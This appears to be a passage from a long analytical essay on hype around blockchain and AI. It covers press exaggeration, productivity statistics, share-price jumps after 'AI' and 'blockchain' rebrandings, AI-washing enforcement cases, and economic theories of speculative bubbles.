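Blockchain reporters often depended on companies too. The false story about Sierra Leone's blockchain election grew out of a start-up's publicity, and a call to the electoral commission would have stopped it. Much of the specialist press had financial ties to the industry. From 2016 to 2023, CoinDesk, one of the largest outlets, belonged to Digital Currency Group, which invested in cryptocurrency companies. That ownership did not stop CoinDesk from publishing, in November 2022, the leaked balance sheet that set off the collapse of FTX, which also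 damaged Digital Currency Group's own lending business.

Journalists don't deserve all the blame. Audétat discusses a 1993 study by Ulrike Felt, which compared how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors between 1987 and 1989. These materials carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. An IBM laboratory in Zurich had made the key discovery in 1986. The American press wrote about future applications and a race with Japan. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers focused more on the technical details and speculated far less.

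The press in all four countries covered the same physics, so the discovery alone can't explain the difference. Felt found that researchers short of money wanted to show the public that their work mattered, and that press attention gave them leverage in competing for funds. American universities were especially aware that they needed public support. Success stories also helped policymakers defend their choice of priorities.

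To trace exaggeration in medical news to its source, Petroc Sumner and colleagues in 2014 compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. But the researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. If the same holds for technology, some press officers are damaging their credibility without getting more coverage, and the subject and claimed novelty may attract reporters more than the overstatement does.

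Brown and Michael observe that the word "breakthrough" misrepresents the long process that leads to a scientific result. OpenAI, for example, had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, mainly added further training on people's ratings and a free web page with a text box, but to most people it looked as if AI had arrived overnight.

Frightening claims spread just as hopeful ones do, and critics who repeat them can build up a technology's reputation. Audétat recalls a Swiss school visit in 2017 when a boy of about 16 said that robots would soon do everything and that what he was learning would be useless "tomorrow".

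### Gains that nobody announces

In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation. Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that switch machines on and off in the right order, arguably changed factories more. Robots got more attention because their arms looked better on television than controllers, which were grey boxes inside cabinets.

Large gains can also go unnoticed because they have many small causes. The price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5 fell 286-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, an average of 22% a month. Smaller models, better chips, more efficient software and competition between suppliers all contributed. If four such causes each cut the price by a factor of four, together they would cut it by a factor of 256 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). An engineer responsible for a tenth of one of these causes has done valuable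 work, but the contribution is too small to make a news story.

Ethereum's engineers also had difficulty getting gradual progress noticed. The March 2024 change that cut fees on rollups to a few cents is called "proto-danksharding", and someone sending $20 to a relative would have noticed, at most, that the app had become cheaper to use.

Dandurand and colleagues contrast Google's use of AI to suggest short replies to emails, which worked, with Tesla's self-driving car and IBM's Watson system for diagnosing patients, two promises that had not produced convincing results by 2020. If each suggested reply saves 10 seconds and an office worker uses six a day, the worker saves a minute a day, or nearly four hours over a working year. No one's job changes and no employer reorganises anything. Across 100 million workers, though, the savings would exceed 380 million hours a year, roughly what 200,000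 full-time employees work.

### The productivity J-curve

National statistics should show such gains eventually, but probably late. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives one reason. Firms have to do a lot of other work before they benefit from a technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI. They have to clean up their data, redesign jobs and train people. Statisticians largely record this work as a cost, although its results, like a new building, will be useful for years.

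A hypothetical insurance company has 100 employees, whose claims processing is worth $10 million a year to the business. For two years, ten of them stop processing claims to prepare the company to use AI. After that, all 100 process claims and get 15% more done.

| Year | Employees processing claims | Measured output per employee | Preparation, unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $100,000 | None |
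| 1 and 2 | 90 | $90,000 | $1 million a year |
| 3 onwards | 100 | $115,000 | None |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%. If the preparation is worth what it costs, this fall is misleading, because the staff are producing as much value as before and the statistics omit a tenth of it. In year 3, measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain comes from the $2 million of preparation, which nobody counted as an input. If wear and a normal return on that investment come to $500,000 a year, the technology's real contribution is $1 million a year, or 10% instead of 15%. On a graph, the dip and later rise look a little like a letter J.

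Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures, once they included unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred this investment from companies' stock market values. If investors are too optimistic, as they may be during a boom, the method counts their optimism as investment.

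There is also some direct evidence of the dip. McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, studied US manufacturers using census surveys covering 2017 and 2021. They found that factories lost productivity at first when they adopted AI, while earlier adopters later tended to grow faster. The factories mostly used AI for tasks such as inspecting parts and predicting breakdowns, so the timing may differ for language models, which an employee can start using without asking anyone.

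For a while, then, there is no reliable figure to check a bold forecast against, whether the forecast is too high or too low. People can also use the J-curve to excuse early losses. The Australian exchange and its brokers spent years on this kind of preparation for a system that never launched. Early losses look much the same whether or not the preparation will lead to gains, so an analyst would need to check whether particular tasks are getting faster or cheaper.

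### When success changes the name

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once it works. In the late 1990s, when neural networks were out of fashion, one developed at Bell Labs was reading more than a tenth of all the cheques written in the United States. Any bank customers who thought about it considered it a cheque-reading machine. People also stopped calling spam filters and route planners AI.

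The record is distorted when people stop calling successful projects AI. If four out of ten AI projects succeed and people come to think of those four as ordinary software, anyone who later looks up what became of "AI" will find only the six failures. Meanwhile, people still use the name "AI" for the next technology they claim will be disruptive.

The tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it works is weaker than it used to be. More than a billion people use language models and still call them AI, partly because companies now want the label and attach it to products that barely qualify. A working technology seems to keep its name longer when the name is fashionable.

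AI's successes lost their label because people took them for granted, but blockchain's promoters had reason to get away from theirs. Banks began to say "distributed ledger" early on, partly to keep their distance from Bitcoin. After the crashes and the failed consortia, many firms moved on to "tokenisation" and "digital assets". In 2024 JPMorgan renamed its blockchain business from Onyx to Kinexys. Tokenised funds still use a blockchain, so anyone who counts only projects that advertise the word will miss them. Treating tokenisation as a new idea also makes it easy to overlook earlier failures such as TradeLens.

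Names and descriptions also vary with the audience. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes how promoters present the same technology as brand new to investors and as nothing unusual to people worried about its risks. Promoters said that genetic modification would create a new society, but also that it was what plant breeders had always done. Many ICO promoters told buyers that their token would remake an industry, and regulators that it was like a voucher for a future service. AI companies predict that AI will transform all office work, but in copyright cases they have compared training a model to a person learning from books. Joly warns that this can create distrust when people hear both accounts.

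### What bold promises pay for

There is a serious argument for claims of disruption, despite the usual complaint that they crowd out steady improvement. Many improvements are worth making only if other people make theirs at the same time, and a bold shared promise can persuade them to.

Computer chips are the classic case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. He was extrapolating from an observed trend, but the industry turned his forecast into a schedule. From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers published joint roadmaps that set out what lenses, chemicals and machines they would need by which year. A lens maker could invest in the next generation because it expected everyone else to be ready. Each step was an incremental improvement, but a promise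 of "somewhat better chips" probably would not have coordinated hundreds of suppliers.

Ethereum's founders sold their first tokens by promising a new kind of computer that no one would control. That money helped pay for the early work of a community of engineers who, eight years later, eliminated almost all of the network's electricity use. In AI, companies raised enough money to train very large models by promising general intelligence. A promise to save office workers a minute a day would not have raised that much. Engineers then found ways to get the same performance from much smaller models.

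Such examples come from promises that worked out at least in part. Joly makes the opposite case with genetically modified crops, where money and research careers went into one approach and shut out methods based on farm ecology. But Joly accepts that nobody can be sure the chosen path was the best one.

Evidence that hype takes money away from better uses is thin, mainly because no one can observe where the money would have gone instead. Speculators who bought tokens in 2017, for example, would not otherwise have funded message standards for ports. Ewens and colleagues found a shift away from complex technologies, but they attribute it to cheaper testing, not hype. Because total funding was growing, complex technologies could also have received more money even as their share fell. In a 2020 study, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics in AI research had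 stopped growing and that companies' research was narrower than universities'. Hype might have crowded out other research, or researchers might have been responding sensibly to the success of neural networks.

Crowding out is easier to show inside one organisation, where staff and budgets are limited. The Australian exchange chose a conventional system almost eight years after it first invested in a blockchain company, and brokers had to keep using the old software in the meantime. The evidence from shipping is less clear. Maersk was a founding member of the association that began writing common data standards in 2019, while it was also promoting TradeLens. The bolder project therefore did not prevent work on the standards, but no one knows whether it delayed them.

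## Do investors reward companies for saying "blockchain" or "AI"?

Start-ups that talked about disruption were slightly more likely to get funded, but they raised less money. Listed companies see how investors react to a bold announcement sooner, because their share price can change within minutes. Investors have often rewarded companies for using fashionable words, but mainly very small companies, and many of the gains faded within a few months.

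### How an event study works

To measure the reward, researchers use an *event study*. They take a share's return around an announcement and subtract the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

*R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. *α* is the share's usual drift, and *β* is how strongly it moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often the previous year.

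Suppose the invented freezer company renames itself Freezer AI. Its shares have no drift and usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. The market rises 2% on the day of the announcement, so the shares' expected return is 3%. They rise 12%, which makes the abnormal return 9%. If the abnormal returns on the days before and after are 1% and −2%, the cumulative abnormal return over the three days is 8%.

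One company proves little. If this share's abnormal return typically varies by 6 percentage points a day, a 9% jump is unusual but not extraordinary. Averaging 36 such companies cuts the noise to 1 point, and luck could hardly explain an average jump of 9%. (The noise is larger if all 36 make their announcements in the same excited month, because their shares then tend to move together.)

It is much harder to tell whether a gain lasts. Noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so over 60 days it reaches about 46 points for one company (6 × √60) and nearly 8 for the average of 36. Researchers can be sure of a 9% jump on the first day but unable to tell whether any of it remains two months later.

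### Dotcom names

The best-known study of this kind, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999, during the internet boom. Their cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The return was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, which suggests investors were responding to the name.

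The researchers found no reversal. But their sample ends in July 1999, and internet shares began to crash the following March, so the gains lasted only as long as the boom. Almost all of the companies also traded outside the main exchanges, where a few eager buyers can move a price sharply. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues studied companies that dropped their dotcom names after the crash, and found abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days.

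### Blockchain names and announcements

Fewer companies renamed themselves after blockchain. *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, by the fund manager Owen Lamont, cites a study that found 31 between 2015 and 2019. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), an automated digest of web sources, describes a sample of 82 renamed companies in 13 countries whose shares gained 32% by the next day but only 3.5% after 30 days. Because the digest is automated, it is weak evidence for the exact figures, but studies of blockchain announcements also found gains that faded.

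Listed US companies must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on Form 8-K. The accounting researchers Cheng, De Franco, Jiang and Lin searched all the 8-Ks filed between January 2009 and June 2018 and ended up with a sample of 82 companies (*Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They classed a company's first mention of blockchain as "existing" if the company had a track record or a serious commitment, and "speculative" if it had neither. Speculative companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, for example while announcing a new board member. From January 2017, 77% of the companies disclosing were speculative.

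Investors bid up the speculative companies' shares over the first seven days, but most of that gain disappeared within 30 days. Investors hardly reacted to the existing companies, perhaps because they already knew about the products. The jumps were larger when bitcoin was rising. Cheng and colleagues also found that the existing companies' shares later followed the bitcoin price more closely than the speculative companies' shares did, so buyers who wanted exposure to blockchain had paid extra for the speculative companies, which offered less of it.

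Cahill and colleagues (2020), in *I am a blockchain too*, studied 713 blockchain announcements worldwide and found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day. Returns were higher for small companies, for speculative plans, and in late 2017 and early 2018. Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2019), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, found an average jump of almost 13% when companies first revealed an investment in blockchain, followed by reversals over the next three months. The gains held up much better for credible investments, such as those at an advanced stage. Substance therefore seems to have affected whether a gain lasted more than how large it was on the day.

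Even if a price jump fully reverses, some investors gain and others lose. If a share goes from $100 to $113 and back, someone who held it throughout is no worse off, but someone who bought at $113 has lost 11.5%, and the seller has kept that money. Someone who knows about the announcement beforehand can profit by buying before the jump and selling before the reversal.

### Long Island Iced Tea

On 21 December 2017, Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small New York drinks company, announced that it would change its name to Long Blockchain Corp. Bitcoin had come close to $20,000 a few days earlier. The company's shares rose by almost 300%, although it had no blockchain product and went on selling iced tea. It planned to buy bitcoin mining machines but never did.

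The SEC (2021) alleged that Eric Watson, who helped run the company without investors knowing, signed a confidentiality agreement and then tipped off a stockbroker friend about the coming announcement. The broker allegedly passed the tip to a third man, who bought 35,000 shares and sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of more than $160,000.

Nasdaq delisted the company's shares in 2018. The company stopped filing accounts the same year, Newsday reports. In February 2021 the SEC revoked the shares' registration and found that the company's blockchain business "never became operational", according to Crowdfund Insider's *US SEC Suspends Trading of Iced Tea Company that Pivoted to Blockchain*. The name change was legal, and the company had disclosed it. The SEC acted because of the missing accounts and the alleged insider trading, neither of which is specific to blockchain.

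### AI names

Lamont found 33 companies on the major US exchanges that took AI-related names between 2023 and April 2026, more than half of them in 2025. Many had followed an earlier fashion, such as The NFT Gaming Co, which became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse, which became Global Mofy AI. As far as Lamont knows, few of these name changes produced a striking rise in the share price.

Allbirds was an exception. The maker of wool trainers was worth more than $3 billion in 2021, but it lost $77 million in 2025 and then agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. In April 2026 it announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Fortune (2026) notes that it had "no history whatsoever" in computing. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. According to Brown (2026),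 a columnist for the Financial Mail, the shares peaked at over $24, up from about $2, but were back below $10 by the end of the month.

The company had arranged $50 million of financing to buy chips, enough for about 1,250 GPUs at roughly $40,000 each, installed. CoreWeave, an established company in the same business, had more than 250,000 at the end of 2024. The Star's *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave* (2026) quotes the fund manager Mark Malek as saying that the market "is pricing narrative."

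The day after the Allbirds announcement, shares in Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550, rose 129% because it was adding "AI" to its name. Lamont argues that such jumps are not always an efficient market's response to news of a strategy that might be worth more, because prices also jump at companies that have announced nothing. When Greenland was in the headlines in January 2026, shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company based in New Jersey, rose 24%.

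Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026) puts the combined gain of 28 companies with new AI names at $8.7 billion at its peak, more than half of which was gone by July. The peak figure overstates what most shareholders could have collected. It is also small next to the value of Nvidia alone, which was $4.8 trillion in April. Lamont considers such name changes a minor symptom of a bubble and doubted at the time that there was one. Whether there was a bubble depends much more on the prices of the largest companies.

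### Talking about AI on earnings calls

Large companies rarely change their names, but their executives talk about AI on earnings calls, where they present results to investors. In *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, Jia, Li and colleagues studied 2,015 companies and found that the share of calls mentioning generative AI was 0.34% in the quarter before ChatGPT appeared and soon rose to 9.25%. By the spring of 2026, "AI" came up on 337 calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, compared with a ten-year average of 103 (Butters, 2026, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*).

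To separate substance from buzzwords, Soto (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared what executives at 4,589 US companies said with what AI researchers were writing. In *Research in Commotion*, software turned each answer on a call into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and did the same for summaries of the most-cited computer science papers of the previous three years. The closer a company's lists were to those of the papers, the higher its score. Soto also counted how often executives said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".

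A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra abnormal return of 0.24% on the day after the call, or $24 million for a company worth $10 billion. The effect was still measurable after 30 days but not after 60, though noise in the longer windows may partly explain that. The number of buzzwords had no measurable effect on share prices. Companies with higher scores also increased their investment spending faster for about a year, but Soto found no effect on productivity or employment over the following three years.

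This result doesn't contradict the Allbirds case, because the companies are very different. Professional analysts follow most large firms, and when two thirds of the S&P 500 mention AI, analysts learn almost nothing from another mention. A study by Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Larridin found that none of the public signs of AI adoption it examined predicted share returns over the next four months, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. However, suppliers of AI infrastructure, which were selling equipment to AI companies, beat comparable companies by about 32 percentage points.

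Investors also react to what the technology can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks US companies by how closely their shares had moved with the growth of AI use. Around 29 releases of leading models, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 1.1 percentage points more over three days than shares in the least exposed. Around releases from less prominent developers, the gap was about 0.3 points.

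News about AI can also push prices down. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that companies earning money from older computer systems lost 6.4% on average around news about AI agents on 24 February 2026. The paper describes this result as exploratory, and the reaction varied widely between companies. It suggests that investors were responding to more than the word "AI", because they singled out the businesses that agents threaten most.

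### AI washing

*AI washing* means overstating or inventing a company's use of AI to attract investors or customers. One way to look for it is to compare how much a company talks about AI with how much it invests in it. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) does this for about 2,300 listed Chinese companies and finds much talk but little investment in 12.4% of about 45,000 quarterly observations. It cites a similar figure, 10.8%, for the United States. This mismatch is only a warning sign, because a company can use AI heavily by renting it from another company. Court cases and settlements give better evidence about particular claims.

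The SEC announced its first AI-washing settlements, with two investment advisers, in March 2024. Intelligize's *SEC Dings Investment Advisors for AI Washing; Are Public Companies Next?* reports that Delphia told clients its AI used their personal data to predict which companies would "make it big", so that they could invest "before everyone else". The SEC found that Delphia had never used client data this way. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim until 2023. Global Predictions advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and promised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both statements false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

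In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had not told investors that another company owned the AI in its early version, or how often people had to step in to take the order. State of AI, a website that tracks the industry, describes the case as the first of its kind against a publicly traded company.

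Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website without human help. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were filling in the order forms by hand. Nate had run out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

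Even venture investors, who are supposed to be good at spotting this, could miss it because a purchase typed in by a contractor looks the same to the customer as one completed by software, though it may take longer. Saniger also allegedly kept the automation figures secret even from most employees. An investor could have found out by asking to watch the software place a hundred orders.

Not every fraud at an AI company is AI washing. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose company AllHere made a chatbot for schools (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors alleged that she had claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020 when the real figure was about $11,000. The alleged lies concerned AllHere's customers and accounts.

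Some of the cases in 2026 were cruder. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit against two shell entities that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. People posing as advisers from well-known financial firms recruited the investors in WhatsApp groups and sent them trading signals attributed to a nonexistent AI platform. The scheme used both "crypto" and "AI" to attract investors, though "crypto" alone might have been enough a few years earlier.

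In late October, the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said the agency was now reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links this to concern about how companies are paying for data centres. These companies' claims will be harder to judge than Nate's, because investigators can count how many orders a program completed, but a forecast of demand for computing in 2030 may be honest and still turn out badly wrong.

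### From mining to AI data centres

Some companies carried useful assets from one boom to the other. Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017, under the name Atlantic Crypto, to earn ether by running proof-of-work calculations on GPUs. Ether's price collapsed the next year, and they began renting computing power to animators and AI researchers instead. In September 2022 Ethereum abandoned proof of work, which ended the main use of GPUs in mining. ChatGPT came out eleven weeks later. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, though it lost $863 million that year. It went public in March 2025.

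Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, went bankrupt in December 2022. It recovered, and from June 2024 it signed contracts to host CoreWeave's chips at its sites. By early 2025 the contracts covered about 590 megawatts of power and were due to bring in $10.2 billion over twelve years, or $1.4 million per megawatt each year, with CoreWeave paying for the electricity.

Mining earned much less. In 2025 an efficient bitcoin machine used about 20 joules for every trillion guesses, so one megawatt powered 50,000 trillion guesses a second. At typical 2025 rates, that brought in about $2,500 a day, or $0.9 million a year. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour cost $0.44 million, which left less than half a million dollars to pay for the machines and everything else. A miner's income also varies with the price of bitcoin, whereas a long contract provides steady income if the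 customer can pay.

What AI companies wanted from the miners was mainly the connection to the power grid. A large new connection in the United States can take several years to get, and miners already had theirs, along with the land, substations and power contracts. Most of the rest was of little use:

- **Bitcoin chips:** These compute SHA-256 hashes and nothing else, so they can't run a language model.
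- **GPUs from ether mining:** These can do other work, but many had too little memory and too slow a link between chips to train large models.
- **Buildings:** A mining shed needs fans and can switch off when electricity is expensive. An AI data centre needs denser cooling, fast fibre connections and backup power, and costs around $10 million per megawatt before anyone installs a chip. A mining shed often costs less than $1 million.

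Cipher Mining renamed itself Cipher Digital in February 2026, and its market value rose by about half, to almost $10 billion, according to Keenable. Interactive Brokers considers former miners such as Cipher more convincing than most renamed companies because large cloud firms want their sites. Cipher already had long leases with such firms, so an event study of the name change alone could wrongly attribute the value of those leases to the new name.

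### Venture money

Venture capital also moved towards AI, but little of it can have come from blockchain. Estimates from the data firms CB Insights, Crunchbase and Galaxy, which define the categories differently, give roughly these shares of worldwide venture funding:

| Year | Blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% | 11% |
| 2022 | 6% | 10% |
| 2023 | 4% | 18% |
| 2024 | 4% | 35% |
| 2025 | 4–5% | 50% |

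Blockchain start-ups raised about $17 billion less in 2023 than in 2022. AI start-ups raised about $160 billion more in 2025 than in 2023. That increase is over nine times the blockchain decline, so most of the new money must have come from other sectors or from investors who had not been funding start-ups before.

Before it collapsed, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a young and little-known AI company. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay the exchange's customers.

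## How does enthusiasm turn into a speculative bubble?

The price jumps that followed company name changes were mostly brief and confined to very small firms. A speculative bubble can last for months or years, but only if enthusiasts keep setting the price and sceptics can't or won't push it down. Economists disagree about how this happens, and some argue that shares in a new technology can soar and crash even if investors make no mistakes.

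### When pessimists cannot bet

Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $50 and the other half think it is worth $150. Someone who thinks the share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later, ideally for less. If selling short is as easy as buying, the two groups roughly balance each other and the price settles near $100. If nobody can sell short, the pessimists can only avoid owning the share. If the optimists have enough money to buy every share, they then compete only with one another, and the price ends up near $150 even though the average estimate is still $100.

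The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, work it out for opinions spread evenly around an average *μ*, from *μ* − *κ* to *μ* + *κ*. Let *s* be the discount that investors would demand for the risk of holding all the shares. With free short selling, the price is *μ* − *s*. Without it, and if *κ* is at least as large as *s*, the price is:

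*P* = *μ* + *κ* − 2√(*κs*)

If opinions of a share's value range from $50 to $150 and *s* is $2, the price is $98 with short selling and $130 without it. The higher price is still below $150 because the most optimistic buyers limit their risk, so slightly less optimistic ones have to hold some of the shares. If the company issues four times as many shares, *s* rises to $8 and the price falls to $92 with short selling and $110 without it. The overpricing shrinks from $32 to $18 because people with more moderate views have to hold the extra shares.

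Dotcom shares behaved much like this. Insiders at newly listed internet companies had to wait months before selling their shares, so few were on the market. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong) shows that prices should drop when such a restriction expires. Many restrictions expired in early 2000, just as the crash began.

An even clearer case is Palm, a maker of pocket computers. In early 2000 its parent company, 3Com, sold 5% of Palm to the public and kept the rest. Xiong (2013), in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, recounts that 3Com's remaining stake was soon worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com, which implied that 3Com's other businesses were worth far less than zero. Traders could see the error but could find few Palm shares to borrow and sell short. As borrowing became easier over the next few months, the gap closed.

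Making it easier to bet against bitcoin may have helped end its 2017 boom. US exchanges launched bitcoin futures that December, which made it much easier to bet on a fall, and the price peaked within days. Galina Hale and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2018, argued that the two were connected. But ether, which had no such futures on those exchanges, peaked about a month later and fell further, so futures can't be the whole explanation.

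Miller's argument depends on pessimists who would bet against the share if they could, and there may be few of them. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied 5,306 episodes between 1980 and 2023 in which an expensive US share at least doubled within a year and then lost at least half its value. Powell (2026) reports in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* that only 7% of analysts' forecasts at the peak predicted a negative return. Analysts disagreed mainly about how much the share would rise. If even the least enthusiastic investors are too optimistic, easier short selling will not bring the price down to a sensible level.

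Analysts are an imperfect guide to what investors think, though. The same analysts expected the average share to return 35% in a year, several times the normal return, so their forecasts would miss a lot of pessimism. These shares were also expensive to borrow, which suggests that at least some people wanted to bet against them.

### Buying in order to sell

In Miller's model, the price never exceeds the most optimistic investor's valuation. In 1978, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can exceed this valuation if investors expect to resell later to someone who has become more optimistic than they are.

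Suppose two groups both think a share is worth $100 today. Next year the company will publish its sales figures, which one group trusts, and its customer numbers, which the other trusts. Each group expects its own valuation to move to either $120 or $80, with equal odds, and one group's valuation will rise when the other's falls. Without short selling, next year's price will be $120 whatever happens, because the more optimistic group will buy all the shares. Ignoring interest, everyone should therefore be willing to pay $120 now, although nobody thinks the company is worth more than $100 a share. The extra $20 is the value of being able to sell to someone more optimistic.

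Scheinkman and Xiong built a full model on this idea. Each group is overconfident about its favourite source of information, and shares change hands whenever one group becomes more optimistic than the other. This explains why bubbles usually come with very heavy trading. At the peak of the dotcom boom, internet shares made up about 6% of the US stock market's value but 20% of its trading volume. Vasudevan (2024) provides some direct evidence of the motive, finding that surveyed investors who consider others too optimistic still expect prices to rise in the short term before falling back.

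An asset's price can stay high even when everyone can work out that it is nearly worthless. Between 2005 and 2008, eighteen Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave holders the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Share prices then rose so far above the fixed prices that most of these rights were almost certain to expire unused. Xiong reports that while a warrant's calculated value was practically zero, traders still exchanged an average of more than three times the entire issue each day. At one point the WuLiang warrant cost more than its fixed selling price, so exercising it would not have recovered the purchase price even if the company's shares had fallen to zero. Chinese law banned short selling at the time.

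The warrants are strong evidence that prices can exceed any reasonable valuation, but weaker evidence of what the buyers were thinking, because many were inexperienced and may not have understood what they owned. The resale theory also assumes that investors are overconfident, without explaining why they would be more overconfident about internet companies than about freezer makers.

In *Bubbles Talk*, Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) cite studies in which greater disagreement came before lower returns. They consider this inconsistent with disagreement causing bubbles, since prices rise while a bubble is growing. But an overpriced share should eventually deliver low returns, so these results could also support Miller.

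### Bitcoin as a spreading story

The economist Robert Shiller thinks optimists mostly catch their optimism from other people. Shiller (2014) calls a bubble "a peculiar kind of fad or social epidemic" and rejects the idea that it is a mass delusion. His leading example in *Narrative Economics* (2019) is bitcoin. People who didn't understand the technology could still repeat its story, which had a mysterious inventor, an escape from banks and governments, and ordinary people who had become rich by buying early.

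Shiller borrows a standard model of how disease spreads, dividing people into those who have not yet accepted the story, believers who are spreading it, and former believers who have lost interest. Let *R* be the average number of people an early believer persuades before losing interest, when nobody else has heard the story. If *R* is below 1, the story dies out. If *R* is above 1, the share of people who ever accept the story, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), and the share who believe it at any one time peaks at 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*.

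| *R* | Ever accept the story | Believe it at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 94% | 30% |

When *R* is 2, the number of believers peaks once half the population has accepted the story. By then, half the people a believer talks to have already heard it, so each believer persuades only one person instead of two before losing interest. After that, the number of believers falls, although the story is still reaching new people. If the price depends on the number of believers, it can start to fall without any bad news.

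Researchers can count news articles, and Shiller shows that coverage of bitcoin rose much as coverage of bimetallism, a campaign for money backed by both gold and silver, had in the nineteenth century. But nobody has measured how many people a bitcoin enthusiast converts, so the *R* of 2 is an assumption, as is the link between believers and the price. The simplest version of the model produces only one wave, but bitcoin had major peaks in 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Modellers can add new versions of the story, like new strains of flu, but with enough of them the model would fit almost any price history.

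Chen and colleagues have made some progress in measuring the stories themselves, using software to track the volume and tone of financial news, how much tone varied between articles, and how far articles concentrated on the same topics. Most of these measures helped predict statistical signs of a bubble, and they improved forecasts for periods not used to build the model. The study does not show that stories cause bubbles, because rising prices also generate news. *The Rise of Reddit* (2025) looks more directly at individual investors, using Reddit posts to study how beliefs form and how they relate to returns and short selling.

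A rising price can persuade investors more than any claim about the technology does. In *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, Powell describes survey evidence that people expect high returns after returns have been high. Suppose good news lifts a price by 10%, which attracts enough new buyers to lift it another 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, with each rise four fifths of the one before. Ignoring compounding, the total rise is 50% (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8)), and most of it comes from people reacting to the price. If each rise were as large as the last, the price would climb until the buyers ran out of money.

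### A rise and fall without folly

Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that a price can rise and collapse even if investors use all the available information sensibly. Their 2006 paper on internet shares starts from a textbook formula for the value of a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate:

price = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

If dividends grow at a constant rate, a share is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate. With a dividend of $1, a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, a share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, which averages $31.25. Uncertainty alone has raised the price by 56%. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though $31.25 was a fair price given what they knew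 at the time.

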